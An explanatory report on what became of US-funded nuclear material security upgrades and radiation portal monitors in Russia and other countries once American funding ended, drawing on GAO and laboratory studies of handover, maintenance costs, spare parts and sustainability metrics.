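# What happens to donor-funded nuclear security equipment after the foreign money ends

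## What did the United States install abroad, and what did it hand over?

Since the early 1990s the United States has paid for fences, alarms, inventory systems and radiation detectors at nuclear sites, border crossings and seaports in Russia and several dozen other countries. American agencies installed the equipment, trained local staff and usually covered maintenance for a few years, after which they expected each recipient to take over the running costs. This work has cost several billion dollars. How much security it still provides depends largely on what the recipients did once the American payments stopped.

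### Why Russia came first

Soviet nuclear sites relied heavily on watching their workers and severely punishing anyone who broke the rules, which required a strong state. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the upheaval exposed gaps in the sites' physical defences and in their records of what they held, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor. Russia inherited between 18,000 and 25,000 warheads, on unclassified American estimates, and about 600 metric tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the two main materials for making nuclear weapons.

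GAO uses 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that could be enough for a bomb. Twenty-five kilograms is one part in 24,000 of the Russian stock, so that much could go missing from a site with poor records without anyone noticing. Known seizures have been much smaller. In January 2007, for example, news media reported that authorities in Georgia had caught a Russian citizen trying to sell about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium.

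In 1991, Congress authorised the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, under which the Department of Defense helped former Soviet states secure their weapons. The Department of Energy began working with Russia on nuclear material in 1993.

### Fences, seals and inventories

In 1995 the Department of Energy created a separate programme for this work, called Material Protection, Control and Accounting (MPC&A). The term also refers to the guards, barriers, access rules, measurements and records that protect nuclear material from theft. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, took over the programme in 2000.

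An MPC&A system has three parts. Physical protection, such as a fence around the storage building, keeps intruders out or slows them down. Material control restricts access to the material and reveals tampering, for example with seals that show whether someone has opened a container. Material accounting uses measuring instruments and a computer database to determine and record how much material a site has and where it is.

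Different equipment protects against different thieves. A fence does little to stop an employee with a valid badge, and NNSA considered insider theft the greatest threat in Russia. Seals and inventories matter more against insiders because they show that something is missing and narrow down when it disappeared.

The department installed these systems in two rounds. The first, which it called rapid upgrades, took six to twelve months and consisted of bricking up windows, strengthening doors and locks, and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. Comprehensive upgrades usually followed over the next 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised accounts. After the donor leaves, a bricked-up window costs almost nothing to run, but a camera network or a database needs spare parts, software and people who understand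 it. Most of the measures against insiders, the threat that worried NNSA most, came in the comprehensive round and so needed the most upkeep.

By the end of September 2006, the department reported that it had "secured" 175 buildings in Russia and elsewhere, but it counted a building as secure once the rapid first-round upgrades were in. GAO found that 51 of the 175 still needed the second round.

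The department could give guards helmets, radios and winter uniforms, but the rules barred it from supplying weapons or paying the guards' wages, so the recipients covered those costs from the beginning.

### How a radiation portal monitor works

The other large category of equipment detects material that has already been stolen or lost. A radiation portal monitor is a fixed detector that sounds an alarm when a truck, container or pedestrian passing through it gives off radiation. The monitors that NNSA supplies detect both gamma rays and neutrons, and GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012) treats the combination as important for finding highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Other American agencies had earlier installed monitors that detect only gamma rays. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006) noted that these are less effective at detecting weapons-usable material and that nearly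 all of them were still in place at the time.

The alarm shows that radiation is present but not what is giving it off. Many harmless things are naturally a little radioactive, including fertiliser, bananas and ceramic tiles. At one seaport that GAO's auditors visited, the monitors produced about 200 alarms a day.

Customs officers therefore have to take a closer look, which is called secondary scanning. They use a handheld instrument, or a more discriminating kind of portal, to identify the radioactive substance and locate it in the container. If that fails, they can open the container. Checking the shipping papers is quicker, and if the papers list ceramic tiles and the alarm fits ceramic tiles, an officer may be inclined to wave the truck through. But a smuggler can exploit this habit by hiding nuclear material among naturally radioactive goods, which is known as masking. An executive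 at a global terminal operator told GAO that exporters can very easily lie about what a container holds. Secondary scanning guards against such lies, but it takes time and holds up traffic.

Secondary scanning doesn't help when smugglers shield radioactive material well enough that the portal monitor never sounds, because nobody then has a reason to scan again.

### The programmes and what they cost

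The MPC&A programme concentrated on Russia. The usual figure of 25 Russian nuclear material sites comes from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020). It counts only sites where NNSA was supporting work in 2010, so it excludes places where the Americans had already finished, as well as major facilities in three closed cities that Russia refused to include. Seven of the 25 sites belong to the weapons complex. The other 18 often hold material for research reactors or other civilian uses. By 2006 the programme had also equipped 15 buildings in nine other countries. The Departments of Energy and Defense had also improved security at 62 Russian warhead sites by the end of fiscal year 2006.

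In 1998 the Department of Energy set up a separate programme, the Second Line of Defense, to install radiation monitors at borders. The name refers to detecting material on smuggling routes if it gets past the locks and fences at its source. Its Core programme started with Russian border crossings, airports and ports, then spread after September 2001 to other former Soviet states and Eastern Europe. By the end of fiscal year 2005 it had equipped 83 sites in Russia, Greece and Lithuania.

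In 2003 the same office added the Megaports Initiative to scan as many containers as possible at large ports, regardless of destination. NNSA planned 100 Megaports and had completed 42 by August 2012, when a proposed budget cut of about 85 per cent halted expansion. The total reached 45 the following year.

NNSA merged the two strands in 2015 under the name Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence. By the end of that fiscal year, it had installed equipment at 575 sites in 53 countries and supplied 96 mobile systems, such as vans fitted with detectors, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2016). The Congressional Research Service's *Energy & Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025) still lists smuggling detection among NNSA's activities, and the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*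 (2025) proposes more "burden sharing" with foreign counterparts.

The published spending figures cover different periods and partly overlap:

| What the money paid for | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security at nuclear material sites in Russia and nine other countries, with related aid | Fiscal years 1993–2006 | About $1.3 billion | GAO, 2007 |
| Security at Russian warhead sites and for warheads in transit | 1995 to fiscal year 2006 | About $920 million | GAO, 2007 |
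| Nuclear material security in Russia alone | Early 1990s to 2014 | More than $1 billion | GAO, 2020 |
| Radiation detection aid from three US departments to 36 countries | Fiscal years 1994–2005 | About $178 million | GAO, 2006 |
| Megaports Initiative | Fiscal year 2003 to December 2011 | About $850 million | GAO, 2012 |
| Second Line of Defense and its successor, all sites | Fiscal years 2011–2015 | About $1 billion | GAO, 2016 |

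Adding up the column would count some dollars twice, because Megaports spending in 2011 appears in two rows and most of the money for Russia appears in two others. The "more than $1 billion" for Russia is also a low minimum, because the breakdown in the 2007 audit shows nearly $1.2 billion spent on material security there by 2006, eight years before the programme ended.

### Handover, and four things that can follow it

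Handover is the point at which the recipient becomes responsible for operating, maintaining and paying for the equipment. NNSA aimed to hand over radiation monitors within three to five years of switching them on. Congress set a legal deadline for handing over the equipment at the Russian material sites, and Russia cut the process short when it ended nearly all cooperation in December 2014.

By NNSA's count, partner countries were paying for the upkeep of 453 of the 575 monitor sites, or 79 per cent, at the end of fiscal year 2015. A country can pay for a monitor whose alarms nobody follows up, so this share is not a success rate. GAO put about 45 per cent of the programme's sites in Russia, which would be roughly 260 of the 575. Even if all 122 sites not yet handed over were Russian, at least 130 or so of the sites counted as "sustained" must have been in Russia, which had just broken off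 most nuclear security work with the United States.

What happens after handover falls into four outcomes, and it is easy to run them together.

The Department of Energy finished upgrades at one Russian facility in 1998 but could not get in from 1999 through 2002. When its staff returned, they found the systems in severe disrepair, and the department spent about $800,000 repairing them. The programme was still running, so this was not a handover, but it shows how much equipment could deteriorate in three years without outside help. Equipment can also fail while appearing to work. In Georgia, GAO's auditors watched border guards inspect vehicles with a handheld detector that nobody had calibrated since 1997, though the manufacturer calls for calibration every year.

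Other equipment works but goes unused. The seaport with 200 alarms a day sent only two or three containers daily for secondary scanning. A working monitor also goes unused when a guard takes a bribe to switch it off. Spare parts will not help in either case, which is the main reason to distinguish unused equipment from broken equipment.

Some recipients maintain the equipment, and a few go further. The Dutch government replaced four American monitors at Rotterdam with more than 40 of its own, at its own expense. This example comes from NNSA's programme plan, and the agency was presumably glad to report it, but replacing donated equipment and adding more is a clear sign of commitment.

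Sometimes nobody outside the country knows whether the equipment still works. This has been true of the 25 Russian nuclear material sites since cooperation ended, because American staff can no longer visit them. The loss of access doesn't show what condition the fences and databases are in, so these sites shouldn't be counted as broken.

### What the evidence consists of

Most of the public evidence comes from GAO audits, which combine agency documents, interviews and visits to a small number of sites. GAO staff visited six countries for the 2006 audit, eight seaports in five countries for the 2012 audit, and 19 sites in Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Georgia for the 2016 audit. GAO chose the 2012 and 2016 sites deliberately and says the results cannot be generalised to other sites. Its finding that seven of eight ports made limited use of their secondary scanners, for example, shows that the problem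 exists in several countries but does not give a rate for all 45 Megaports.

GAO's choice of countries may also bias the findings. Before choosing three for its 2016 audit, GAO ruled out 20 of 34 candidates for reasons that included danger, restricted access and low American spending. Equipment presumably fares worse in places that auditors cannot safely reach, but nobody has measured this.

The gaps are wider in Russia. Rosatom, the state nuclear agency, refused GAO access to its facilities for the 2007 audit, so the auditors visited four civilian, educational and research institutes outside its control. Of the 210 buildings that the Department of Energy planned to upgrade, 124 were in Rosatom's weapons complex. For the 2020 audit, the Russian government declined even interviews, and GAO relied on American site records based mainly on observations from 2014 or earlier. The public version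 also omits information the department judged to be classified.

GAO found in 2006 that the State Department, which coordinated the border aid, kept no master list of the equipment American programmes had supplied. Four of the nine advisers GAO interviewed in recipient countries had no current information on where the handheld detectors were or whether they worked.

Even less information is available about the warhead sites. In 2007 the two American departments had no agreement with the Russian Ministry of Defence on visits to check upkeep at 44 permanent storage sites, and the 2020 audit did not cover warheads.

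## What does it cost to keep the equipment working?

The owner of a radiation monitor has to pay for operators, preventive maintenance, calibration, spare parts, communications, software, training and, eventually, a new monitor. NNSA pays for much of this until handover. It also runs a help desk, according to GAO, and an American laboratory checks the monitors' daily data for faults.

A simple way to put these costs together is to spread the price of a replacement over the years that the equipment lasts:

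*Annual cost = running costs + (replacement price ÷ service life in years)*

As an illustration, if a new monitor costs $100,000 and lasts 13 years, replacement adds about $7,700 a year. This cost is easy to overlook because the bill comes only when the monitor wears out. A customs service that has paid every maintenance bill on time can still be $100,000 short when it needs a new monitor.

### What the running costs consist of

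Every alarm takes staff time, so a monitor with a higher price can be cheaper to own if it produces fewer nuisance alarms, which are set off by harmless goods. At the seaport with about 200 alarms a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 33 hours of work a day, or about four officers working full time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, has noted that monitors with fewer nuisance alarms might let American officers run the lanes remotely, with fewer staff and at a significant saving.

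Preventive maintenance means inspecting and testing equipment before it fails. Its cost is the time each task takes, multiplied by how often technicians do it and their labour rate. *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence Lifecycle Cost Modeling* (Guajardo, Waterworth and Holmes, 2016) used this calculation to see how much maintenance would fit into a budget of $8,000. It considered two preventive tasks, a physical inspection and a functional check, each done between one and 12 times a year. Repairs were paid for first. Sixteen of the 25 solutions examined fitted the budget without skipping any type of maintenance. This was a student project to try out a method, so the $8,000 isn't an estimate of what a real site spends. But paying for repairs first is realistic and a little worrying, because a site with many breakdowns will have less left for the inspections that might prevent the next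 one.

Technicians need small radioactive sources of known strength to calibrate monitors and to test whether a silent one still works. Conner (2023), in *Workshop on Establishing and Operating a National Nuclear Security Support Centre*, includes these sources in a model maintenance plan for an invented country with 60 portal monitors. The plan allows about nine months to buy one, from the licence application to delivery. The three sources together cost 14,250 in the invented currency, compared with 2,500 for a year's spare parts, though the country would not buy new sources every year. The amounts are fictional, and the plan lists 50,000 for routine maintenance in one place and 20,000 for the maintenance contract in another, so they give only a rough picture of the cost categories.

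Communications and software connect the monitors to a central alarm station, where officers see the alarms. Someone has to keep track of network addresses, passwords and software versions. In Conner's plan, changing the alarm station's software means revising the maintenance and operating procedures and the training materials, so even a free update takes staff time.

Conner's budget has a contingency for trucks hitting the monitors and for new computers, but no line for replacing monitors as they wear out. A ministry that copied this budget would cover only the first half of the formula.

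NNSA's published spending combines installation and upkeep, so it can't be used to calculate a maintenance cost per monitor abroad. A better figure comes from the United States' own monitors. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit, *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022), reports that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) spent about $43 million on maintenance over fiscal years 2018 to 2020. CBP had 1,250 monitors in October 2020, so this is roughly $11,500 per monitor per year. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) also spent about $68 million over the same three years on moving, retiring and improving monitors.

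Neither amount includes the officers' wages. The American figure is only a rough guide to upkeep costs elsewhere. A recipient might pay its technicians less than CBP does, but it may have to import parts from the United States and wait for customs to release them.

### Why slow repairs matter so much

The share of time that a monitor works is its availability:

*Availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)*

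Repair time here includes the wait for a part and for someone to fit it. The following figures are illustrative. They assume a site with ten lanes, whose monitors run for an average of 1,000 days before failing and fail independently.

| Repair time | One monitor works | All ten lanes work | Average number of lanes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 99.5% of the time | 95% of the time | 0.05 |
| 30 days | 97% | 74% | 0.3 |
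| 90 days | 92% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 250 days | 80% | 11% | 2 |

The monitor is equally reliable in every row, and only the repair time changes. If repairs took 250 days, the monitor would have to run for 50,000 days between failures, or about 137 years, to get back to 99.5 per cent availability. Shortening repairs by keeping the right spare parts nearby is much easier.

The last column matters because a smuggler needs only one lane without a working monitor. If officers close a lane when its monitor fails, the queue gets longer. If they keep waving trucks through, a site with working monitors in eight of its ten lanes has two where nothing will detect the cargo, and a smuggler who knows which two can use them.

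The 11 per cent figure is not a forecast for any real port, because real failures aren't always independent. One American manager pointed out that a site can keep operating with a single detector down, but is in trouble if it loses the switch that connects all of them (Henderson, Brigantic and colleagues, 2012, *Second Line of Defense Spares Program Assessment*). In the extreme case, where all ten lanes fail together and repairs take 250 days, the whole site works 80 per cent of the time and detects nothing for the other 20.

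NNSA could estimate availability from actual data, at least at some sites. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Methodology for Determining Radiation Portal Monitor Availability from Daily Files* describes how to do this with the daily files that one manufacturer's monitors produce. The recipient would have to agree to share the files.

### What the 2012 spares study found

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which helps NNSA look after the foreign monitors, examined the supply of spare parts in 2012. One result was a rule for how many spares a local maintenance company should hold. *Second Line of Defense Spares Program* (Henderson, Brigantic and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with a company that looks after 28 monitors of the same type at three sites, with six, 14 and eight monitors respectively. If the guideline for a part is four per ten monitors, the company should stock 11 or 12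 (28 × 4 ÷ 10 = 11.2). For other parts the guideline is set per site, so at two per site the company would stock six.

This rule covers stocks, and the study did not combine it with a model of how often parts fail. The team wanted to estimate the average time to failure of important parts and to use Weibull models, which describe how the risk of failure changes as a part ages. It postponed both because the maintenance records weren't good enough. Meanwhile, the programme had to rely on manufacturers' estimates and rules of thumb, and the team called the existing stocking guidelines "of uncertain value".

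The rule doesn't account for how often a part fails or how long a new one takes to arrive. Suppose again that each of the 28 monitors fails every 1,000 days, and that every failure uses up the same part. The rule calls for 11 spares whatever the delivery time. If delivery takes five days, the company can expect 0.14 failures while it waits, so 11 spares is far too many. If delivery takes 250 days, it can expect about seven failures, and 11 spares leaves a reasonable margin.

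The state of the records explains why the team got no further. In principle, anyone can work out what is on a site's shelves by starting with the original stock, subtracting the parts that technicians have used and adding the parts that the programme has bought. Henderson and colleagues found gaps at each step:

- The list of original equipment covered about 80 per cent of sites, and only about 70 per cent of those had all their monitors on it. That makes 56 per cent of sites with a full list.
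- The maintenance database captured about 90 per cent of the parts used, but the names of the parts were buried in free text of up to 2,000 characters.
- The purchasing system missed anything that staff bought by payment card, perhaps 10 per cent of spending on spares.

Even the number of sites was uncertain. The assessment gives 293 in one chapter and 372 in another.

Some shelves held too many spare parts and others had none. One manager said that 90 per cent of his spares had never been used, and it was unclear whether they would still work when he needed them. Elsewhere, staff took parts from the shelf and nobody ordered replacements. Less skilled technicians sometimes replaced one part after another until the fault went away, which used up good parts and left no record of which one had failed. Better training would presumably have saved some of those parts.

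Many of the items that caused trouble were cheap. Several staff mentioned desiccant, a drying agent that protects the electronics from moisture. Some sites ran out of it, and some maintenance companies forgot to change it. One staff member described cabinets with moisture problems so bad that components needed replacing every month. That person thought the real fault was the choice of parts, but the response was to buy more desiccant. Batteries also caused trouble. People could use ordinary rechargeable ones for other purposes, so the programme was moving towards special types, but these are not interchangeable.

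Paperwork could add months to a repair. In Greece it took nine months to get value-added tax removed from American equipment, and the manager was still working on the problem when the team interviewed him. Some managers shipped parts to the US embassy to avoid customs delays. The spares for Greece, Jordan and Israel were stored together in Athens. Sharing spares can reduce the number of parts the programme has to own, but it means Jordan and Israel have to wait for deliveries from abroad. Repairs could also be quick. After lightning struck the system at Valencia, the maintenance crew had it working again within ten days.

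The manager who dealt with Greece had never seen a standard for how many lanes at a port had to be working. He recalled one case when ten lanes were down and the crew concentrated on fixing one.

The team interviewed nine people for the assessment, all from the American side. The study therefore shows what could go wrong, but not how often it did or how the foreign operators saw it. The new parts database included costs, but the team considered them fit only for rough estimates because the quality varied widely and delivery could change the price substantially.

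The country that owns a monitor pays for its removal, which can involve digging up the foundations. Henderson and colleagues could not establish whether NNSA meant to help with new monitors when the old ones wore out.

By the end of fiscal year 2012, NNSA had handed over 243 fixed sites and mobile systems to recipients, who were then paying for them. GAO reports that NNSA did not form its Equipment Lifecycle Working Group, which was to develop models that recipients could use to plan for the cost of repairs and replacement, until 2013.

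### How the United States has looked after its own monitors

The United States began installing radiation monitors at its own ports and border crossings in fiscal year 2003. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) describes a fleet of almost 1,400, with an expected service life of 13 years. As the oldest monitors approached that age, the Department of Homeland Security started planning to replace the entire fleet.

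The department then changed its mind and decided to replace only some of the monitors, about 120 on the northern border and between 150 and 250 at busy ports, mainly to reduce nuisance alarms and the labour they require. Nearly all the monitors were still operating in September 2016, and recent studies suggested that the fleet could last until at least 2030 if the department kept up proactive maintenance and could still get spare parts.

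A monitor from 2003 that lasts until 2030 will have served for 27 years. In the earlier illustration, extending the life of a $100,000 monitor from 13 years to 27 cuts the annual cost of replacement from about $7,700 to $3,700. This saves money overall only if annual upkeep rises by less than the $4,000 difference as the monitor ages.

This is encouraging for recipients because it suggests that the monitors may outlast their expected life of 13 years. But the forecast depended on maintenance, and DHS OIG found in 2022 that the department had let some of it lapse. CBP requires its officers to test whether the monitors can detect radioactive material. Some ports had left the test out of their local procedures, and some didn't tell officers what to do if a monitor was down. The monitors have no built-in failure alert, so a missed test can leave a fault undiscovered.

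The detector panels also deteriorate. CBP examined 271 panels in 2017 and 1,095 in 2018, and replaced all those that needed immediate replacement. It then stopped the examinations, without knowing whether wear had worsened in other panels that had shown early signs of it. CBP described the assessments as exploratory and said it was considering other methods. CWMD, which shares responsibility for the monitors, offered to do the analysis if CBP supplied the data, but CBP declined. The two agencies had no agreed plan for looking after the monitors.

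CBP did track availability, but a monitor can be available while its panels are too worn to detect what they should. The inspector general considered a monitor effective only if it is both available and capable of detecting a threat. This makes GAO's "nearly 100 percent operational" less reassuring, and the same caution applies to the availability figures for the imaginary ten-lane site. The department objected that the audit left out the programme's achievements and its work on more durable panels, but it accepted both recommendations. CBP had told its field offices to add the missing tests in January 2021, before the audit came out, and it promised a plan by June 2022 for monitoring the fleet's condition.

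If lapses like these occur in a country that spends over $14 million a year maintaining its monitors, a lack of money can't be the only explanation. Somebody also has to be responsible for the dull work of testing monitors that appear to be fine.

Replacing the old monitors has also been difficult. GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) found that the new ones for busy ports were more than three years late. It also found that the models in testing produced more nuisance alarms than the monitors already in use, although reducing those alarms was a main reason for buying new ones. In an undated update, GAO says CWMD has dropped the second phase of the purchase but is still acquiring monitors under the first and trying to reduce their alarm rates.

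There is little public evidence for 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 CWMD completed a procedure for identifying gaps in the country's detection capabilities every year, and it plans to use the results when setting its budget. Neither GAO nor the inspector general gives a fleet count more recent than October 2020, and GAO's updates do not mention whether CBP has resumed its checks on worn panels, so it is unclear how many of the original monitors are still expected to last until 2030.

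## How was responsibility meant to pass to the recipient?

GAO found that the Department of Energy had no specific plan for maintaining the equipment at the Russian facility that fell into severe disrepair after 1998. Congress later set a deadline for Russia to pay for everything itself, and NNSA wrote guidelines on what each site should be able to do by then. NNSA drew up a separate list of conditions for radiation monitors.

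### The deadline for Russia

In 2002 Congress directed the department to work with Russia towards an MPC&A system that Russia alone would support by 1 January 2013. NNSA issued interim guidelines in May 2004 and a final version in December 2006. American project teams had to assess how well each site could look after its systems, plan how to fill the gaps, and set out who would pay for upkeep as the deadline approached.

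The American guidelines could not bind Rosatom. From January 2005, a working group from both sides met six times to draft a joint sustainability plan, based largely on those guidelines. The plan would set out what each site had to achieve before Russia took over all the costs, and how the department would fund upkeep until then. In February 2007, NNSA expected a final version that April. The plan covered only sites under Rosatom's control, not civilian institutes such as the four GAO visited.

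The department expected to spend $437.8 million on sustainability support in Russia and other countries from fiscal year 2007 to 2013, or about $63 million a year. At the Russian warhead sites, the Department of Defense planned to stop paying in 2011 and the Department of Energy in 2013. The Russian Ministry of Defence would therefore have had to start paying two years earlier at sites where the Department of Defense had done the work than at those where the Department of Energy had.

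A law setting the date for the Department of Energy to end its funding could not make Russia pay. The department also had no good way of telling whether Russia was ready. Its database tracked upgrades and some site plans, but officials acknowledged to GAO that it did not give an accurate picture of progress towards the 2013 deadline. In early 2007 NNSA was using its sustainability indicators to track 15 sites, and it promised to extend them to the rest.

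In 2010 GAO found that progress was still limited and suggested that Congress consider a later deadline. Congress moved the deadline to 1 January 2018. Russia withdrew in December 2014, three years before the new deadline.

### The seven elements

NNSA revised the guidelines in 2013 but kept their seven "sustainability elements". American project teams rated each site on each element as low, medium, high or unknown. A team that could not see how a site tested its alarms, for example, could choose "unknown" instead of guessing. The ratings had generally improved by 2014, though many sites still had low ones.

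GAO's 2020 audit lists some of the indicators but gives no rule for turning them into a rating. The middle column of the following table paraphrases those indicators, and the right-hand column is an inference about what their absence would look like.

| Element | Would support a high rating | Would support a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The site has clear security roles and makes its own plans | Nobody is sure who is in charge of the alarms |
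| Documentation | Written procedures cover all key tasks and follow Russian regulations | Staff rely on what experienced colleagues remember |
| Training | The site has its own funded courses and a training schedule | Staff wait for the next American course |
| Cost analysis | Managers know the life-cycle costs, including replacement, and plan for them | Managers know only what they spent on repairs last year |
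| Maintenance | The site has an equipment list, spare parts and service contracts | Technicians start looking for a part when something breaks |
| Performance testing | Staff test the system, track incidents and correct faults | Staff assume that a silent detector is working |
| Configuration management | Suitable staff review every change to the system and tell their colleagues | Anyone with access can change the wiring or software |

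Suppose a site has motion detectors in a storeroom, connected to a central alarm station, and one detector fails in its eighth year. A guard finds the fault by walking through the room during a monthly performance test. The site is clearly organised, so he knows which engineer to call. Under the written procedure, he posts someone at the door until the detector works again. The engineer has been trained to tell a failed detector from a broken cable, and because the site maintains its equipment well, there is a spare on the shelf.

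The spare detector is the last one, and the manufacturer no longer makes that model. The managers should have learned from cost analysis years earlier that they would need to replace the whole set. The new detectors have a different field of view, so someone has to check that the shelving does not block them, update the drawings and tell the guards what has changed. This process, called configuration management, also helps protect against insiders, because an employee who can alter the alarm software without a review can create a gap and use it later.

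An average across the elements would be misleading, because a weakness in one can cancel out strengths in the others. A site with six high ratings could have an unprotected storeroom for years if nobody ran the monthly test.

Not every site needed American help with all seven. The Russian Navy, for example, had its own system for managing and training staff at the sites that store its reactor fuel.

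### What the national projects were meant to add

Standards can slip when a new director arrives, even at a site that does well on every element. Some problems, such as a national shortage of trained specialists, are also beyond any one site's control. NNSA therefore ran 11 projects at the national level.

Two of the projects, on regulations and inspections, were meant to give sites a reason to maintain their systems after the Americans had left. For example, a regulation can require a monthly alarm test, and an inspector can check the records. By the end of fiscal year 2006, the regulations project had led to 67 new regulations, 35 per cent of the number planned, according to GAO. NNSA had also sponsored 83 inspections and wanted Russia to have about 125 trained inspectors. But a rule gives a site manager little reason to spend money if the fine for breaking it is very small, and people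 whom GAO interviewed for its 2020 audit thought the fines were negligible.

One project dealt with problems of certification and taxation. Russian nuclear sites cannot legally use uncertified equipment, and the Russian government may refuse to pay for its upkeep. In 2007, eight sites had uncertified American-funded instruments for measuring nuclear material. The department considered certification Russia's job, but it paid for some of it because it might otherwise have had to pay for maintenance indefinitely.

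Four projects concerned people:

- Rosatom's training and technical support project paid for centres where guards and specialists could learn to run the new systems.
- The education project developed degree courses at two Russian universities.
- The protective force project was meant to ensure that sites had enough trained and equipped guards.
- The security culture project encouraged staff to take the rules seriously when nobody was checking.

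Security culture matters because an alarm is of little use if guards habitually ignore it. The department had spent only $1.3 million on security culture by the end of fiscal year 2006, compared with $88.1 million on secure transport, another of the 11 projects. This doesn't prove that the department neglected culture, since armoured railcars cost more than workshops and it had trained 1,800 people by then.

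The transport project protected material while it moved between sites. Another project developed common standards for measuring nuclear material, and the Federal Information System put the sites' accounts into a national computer database. Most facilities had previously kept their inventories on paper. Common measurements and a national database let officials notice when one site records sending more material than another records receiving.

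The last of the 11, MPC&A Operations Monitoring, used video cameras to let Russian officials check that guards were at their posts and that staff followed key procedures. The department had hoped to make this an integral part of its sustainability work, and in 2002 it bought equipment for Rosatom's facilities before Rosatom had agreed to accept it. Rosatom then refused, and by the end of fiscal year 2006 the department had spent about $270,000 storing and maintaining 367 cameras and other unused equipment. Only five sites with weapons-usable material had the system, none of them under Rosatom. The project's goal, as stated in the 2020 audit, covers only sites outside Rosatom, which excludes the entire weapons complex.

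### How the monitors changed hands

The transition phase for radiation monitors begins when the equipment starts working and ends at handover, typically three to five years later. The table summarises the arrangement that GAO describes in its 2016 audit.

| | Transition phase | Post-transition phase |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for upkeep? | Mainly NNSA | The recipient, with limited American help in some cases |
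| Who repairs the monitors? | NNSA provides maintenance assistance | Site staff, the manufacturer or both, as the recipient chooses |
| Who trains the officers? | NNSA, while local instructors prepare to take over | Local instructors |
| Who sees the operating data? | The recipient and NNSA, which analyses the daily files | The recipient, and NNSA if the two keep sharing data |
| How does NNSA check on the site? | It analyses data and visits to watch officers deal with alarms | It relies on continued contact and periodic assessments |

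In three countries with tight budgets or other constraints, NNSA let the government take over particular activities and costs in stages rather than all at once. Richer countries may get no transition phase. Harrington (2016), then NNSA's deputy administrator for nonproliferation, told Congress in *Prevention of Smuggling at U.S. Ports* that the agency shared its expertise with high-income countries such as China but expected them to buy and maintain any equipment themselves.

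NNSA classifies a whole country as "in transition" until the agency has handed over every site there, so a country that already pays for most of its monitors can have the same label as one that pays for none.

The date for finishing all the handovers kept moving back. NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2013 gave a completion date of 2017, four years away, but the request for fiscal year 2016 gave 2023, seven years away. NNSA officials blamed changing threats, construction delays and slow agreements with foreign governments. The programme was also still installing monitors, and each new site started its own transition phase. The delay may have been reasonable if NNSA was refusing to hand over equipment to countries that weren't ready.

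### The three submetrics

NNSA decided whether a country was ready with three internal measures, which it called submetrics. They count the countries and sites that have taken full responsibility for operations and management, for training, and for maintenance and logistics. Behind them are seven principles much like the elements used in Russia, and 15 indicators:

- **Operations and management** has eight indicators. The country must take part in performance assessments, have a national process for dealing with funding and expenses, define each organisation's role, and assign staff. It must also record how the equipment is set up, keep that record up to date, follow standard operating procedures, and have a response plan or a way of calling on experts when officers can't resolve an alarm.
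- **Training** has three. The country needs a training programme, a way of evaluating performance, and experts who can act as instructors.
- **Maintenance and logistics** has four. The country must manage its spare parts, oversee the companies or staff who do the maintenance, schedule and track their work, and be able to obtain and manage the radioactive sources that technicians use to set up the monitors.

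A country has to meet every indicator for an activity before NNSA hands over that activity, and all 15 before it enters the post-transition phase. This rule is stricter on paper than the Russian ratings, where a site could rate high on one element and low on another. It also allows partial handovers. A country with good instructors but no spare parts could take over training while NNSA continued to support maintenance.

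Assessors can still interpret the indicators differently. The seaport with 200 alarms a day and two or three secondary scans might have excellent written operating procedures. The indicator is whether officers use them, so a strict assessor would fail the port, but a lenient one might accept the written procedures alone.

### Ability and willingness to pay

Most of the Russian elements measure a site's ability to run its security systems. These are organisation, documentation, performance testing, configuration management and cost analysis, which shows whether managers know what running the systems will cost. Training and maintenance come closer to measuring willingness to pay, because NNSA looked for funded courses, spare parts and service contracts.

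Even an extended warranty is weak evidence that the recipient has taken responsibility if the donor is paying for it. In fiscal year 2007, for example, the department planned to provide extended warranties for sites in Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan. A warranty bought by the Americans keeps the equipment working for a while, but it doesn't show that the recipient would have bought one.

According to GAO, one indicator in NNSA's 2006 guidelines was whether a site had a budget that covered what its system required, and another was whether it had adequate resources for maintenance and repairs. In the indicators that GAO quotes from the 2013 version, the cost element covers only whether the site has identified its costs and has procedures for planning its spending. GAO selected which indicators to include from each version, so NNSA may have kept the budget test. If NNSA dropped it, a site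 could have earned a high rating without having enough money to cover its costs.

The managers doing the planning often didn't control the money. Rosatom's deputy head said in September 2006 that Russia no longer needed American assistance, but officials at three of the four civilian institutes GAO visited worried about whether they could afford the upkeep, and some of the institutes received no regular government funds for it. You can't tell from a site rating whether a ministry will pay. The funding indicator for radiation monitors is better in this respect because it applies to the whole country, but it too requires only a process for dealing with expenses, and a government with such a process can still approve too little money.

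Staffing is stronger evidence that a recipient will take responsibility, because recipients generally pay their own officers, and a country that assigns people to the monitors is already spending its own money on them. The best test is probably to hand over the bills in stages, as NNSA did in the three countries with tight budgets, while the donor is still there to see which ones go unpaid.

### What a donor can check after it leaves

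After handing over its monitors, NNSA hoped to keep analysing their data, running the help desk and talking to the people in charge. It also had a tool, the Maturity Model, for assessing whether a country's abilities continued to develop. Harrington told Congress that about 85 per cent of the equipped sites had made the transition and that it was "vitally important" to maintain insight into how partners operated their systems. But GAO found that the programme's plan had no goals for the post-transition phase and no criteria for deciding which countries might need more money. NNSA agreed to write a better plan by the end of fiscal year 2016.

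All of these checks depend on the recipient's consent. Data files can reveal a faulty detector, but they are less likely to reveal an officer who waves trucks through after an alarm. Visits are better for detecting that, although officers may follow procedure more carefully while the Americans are watching.
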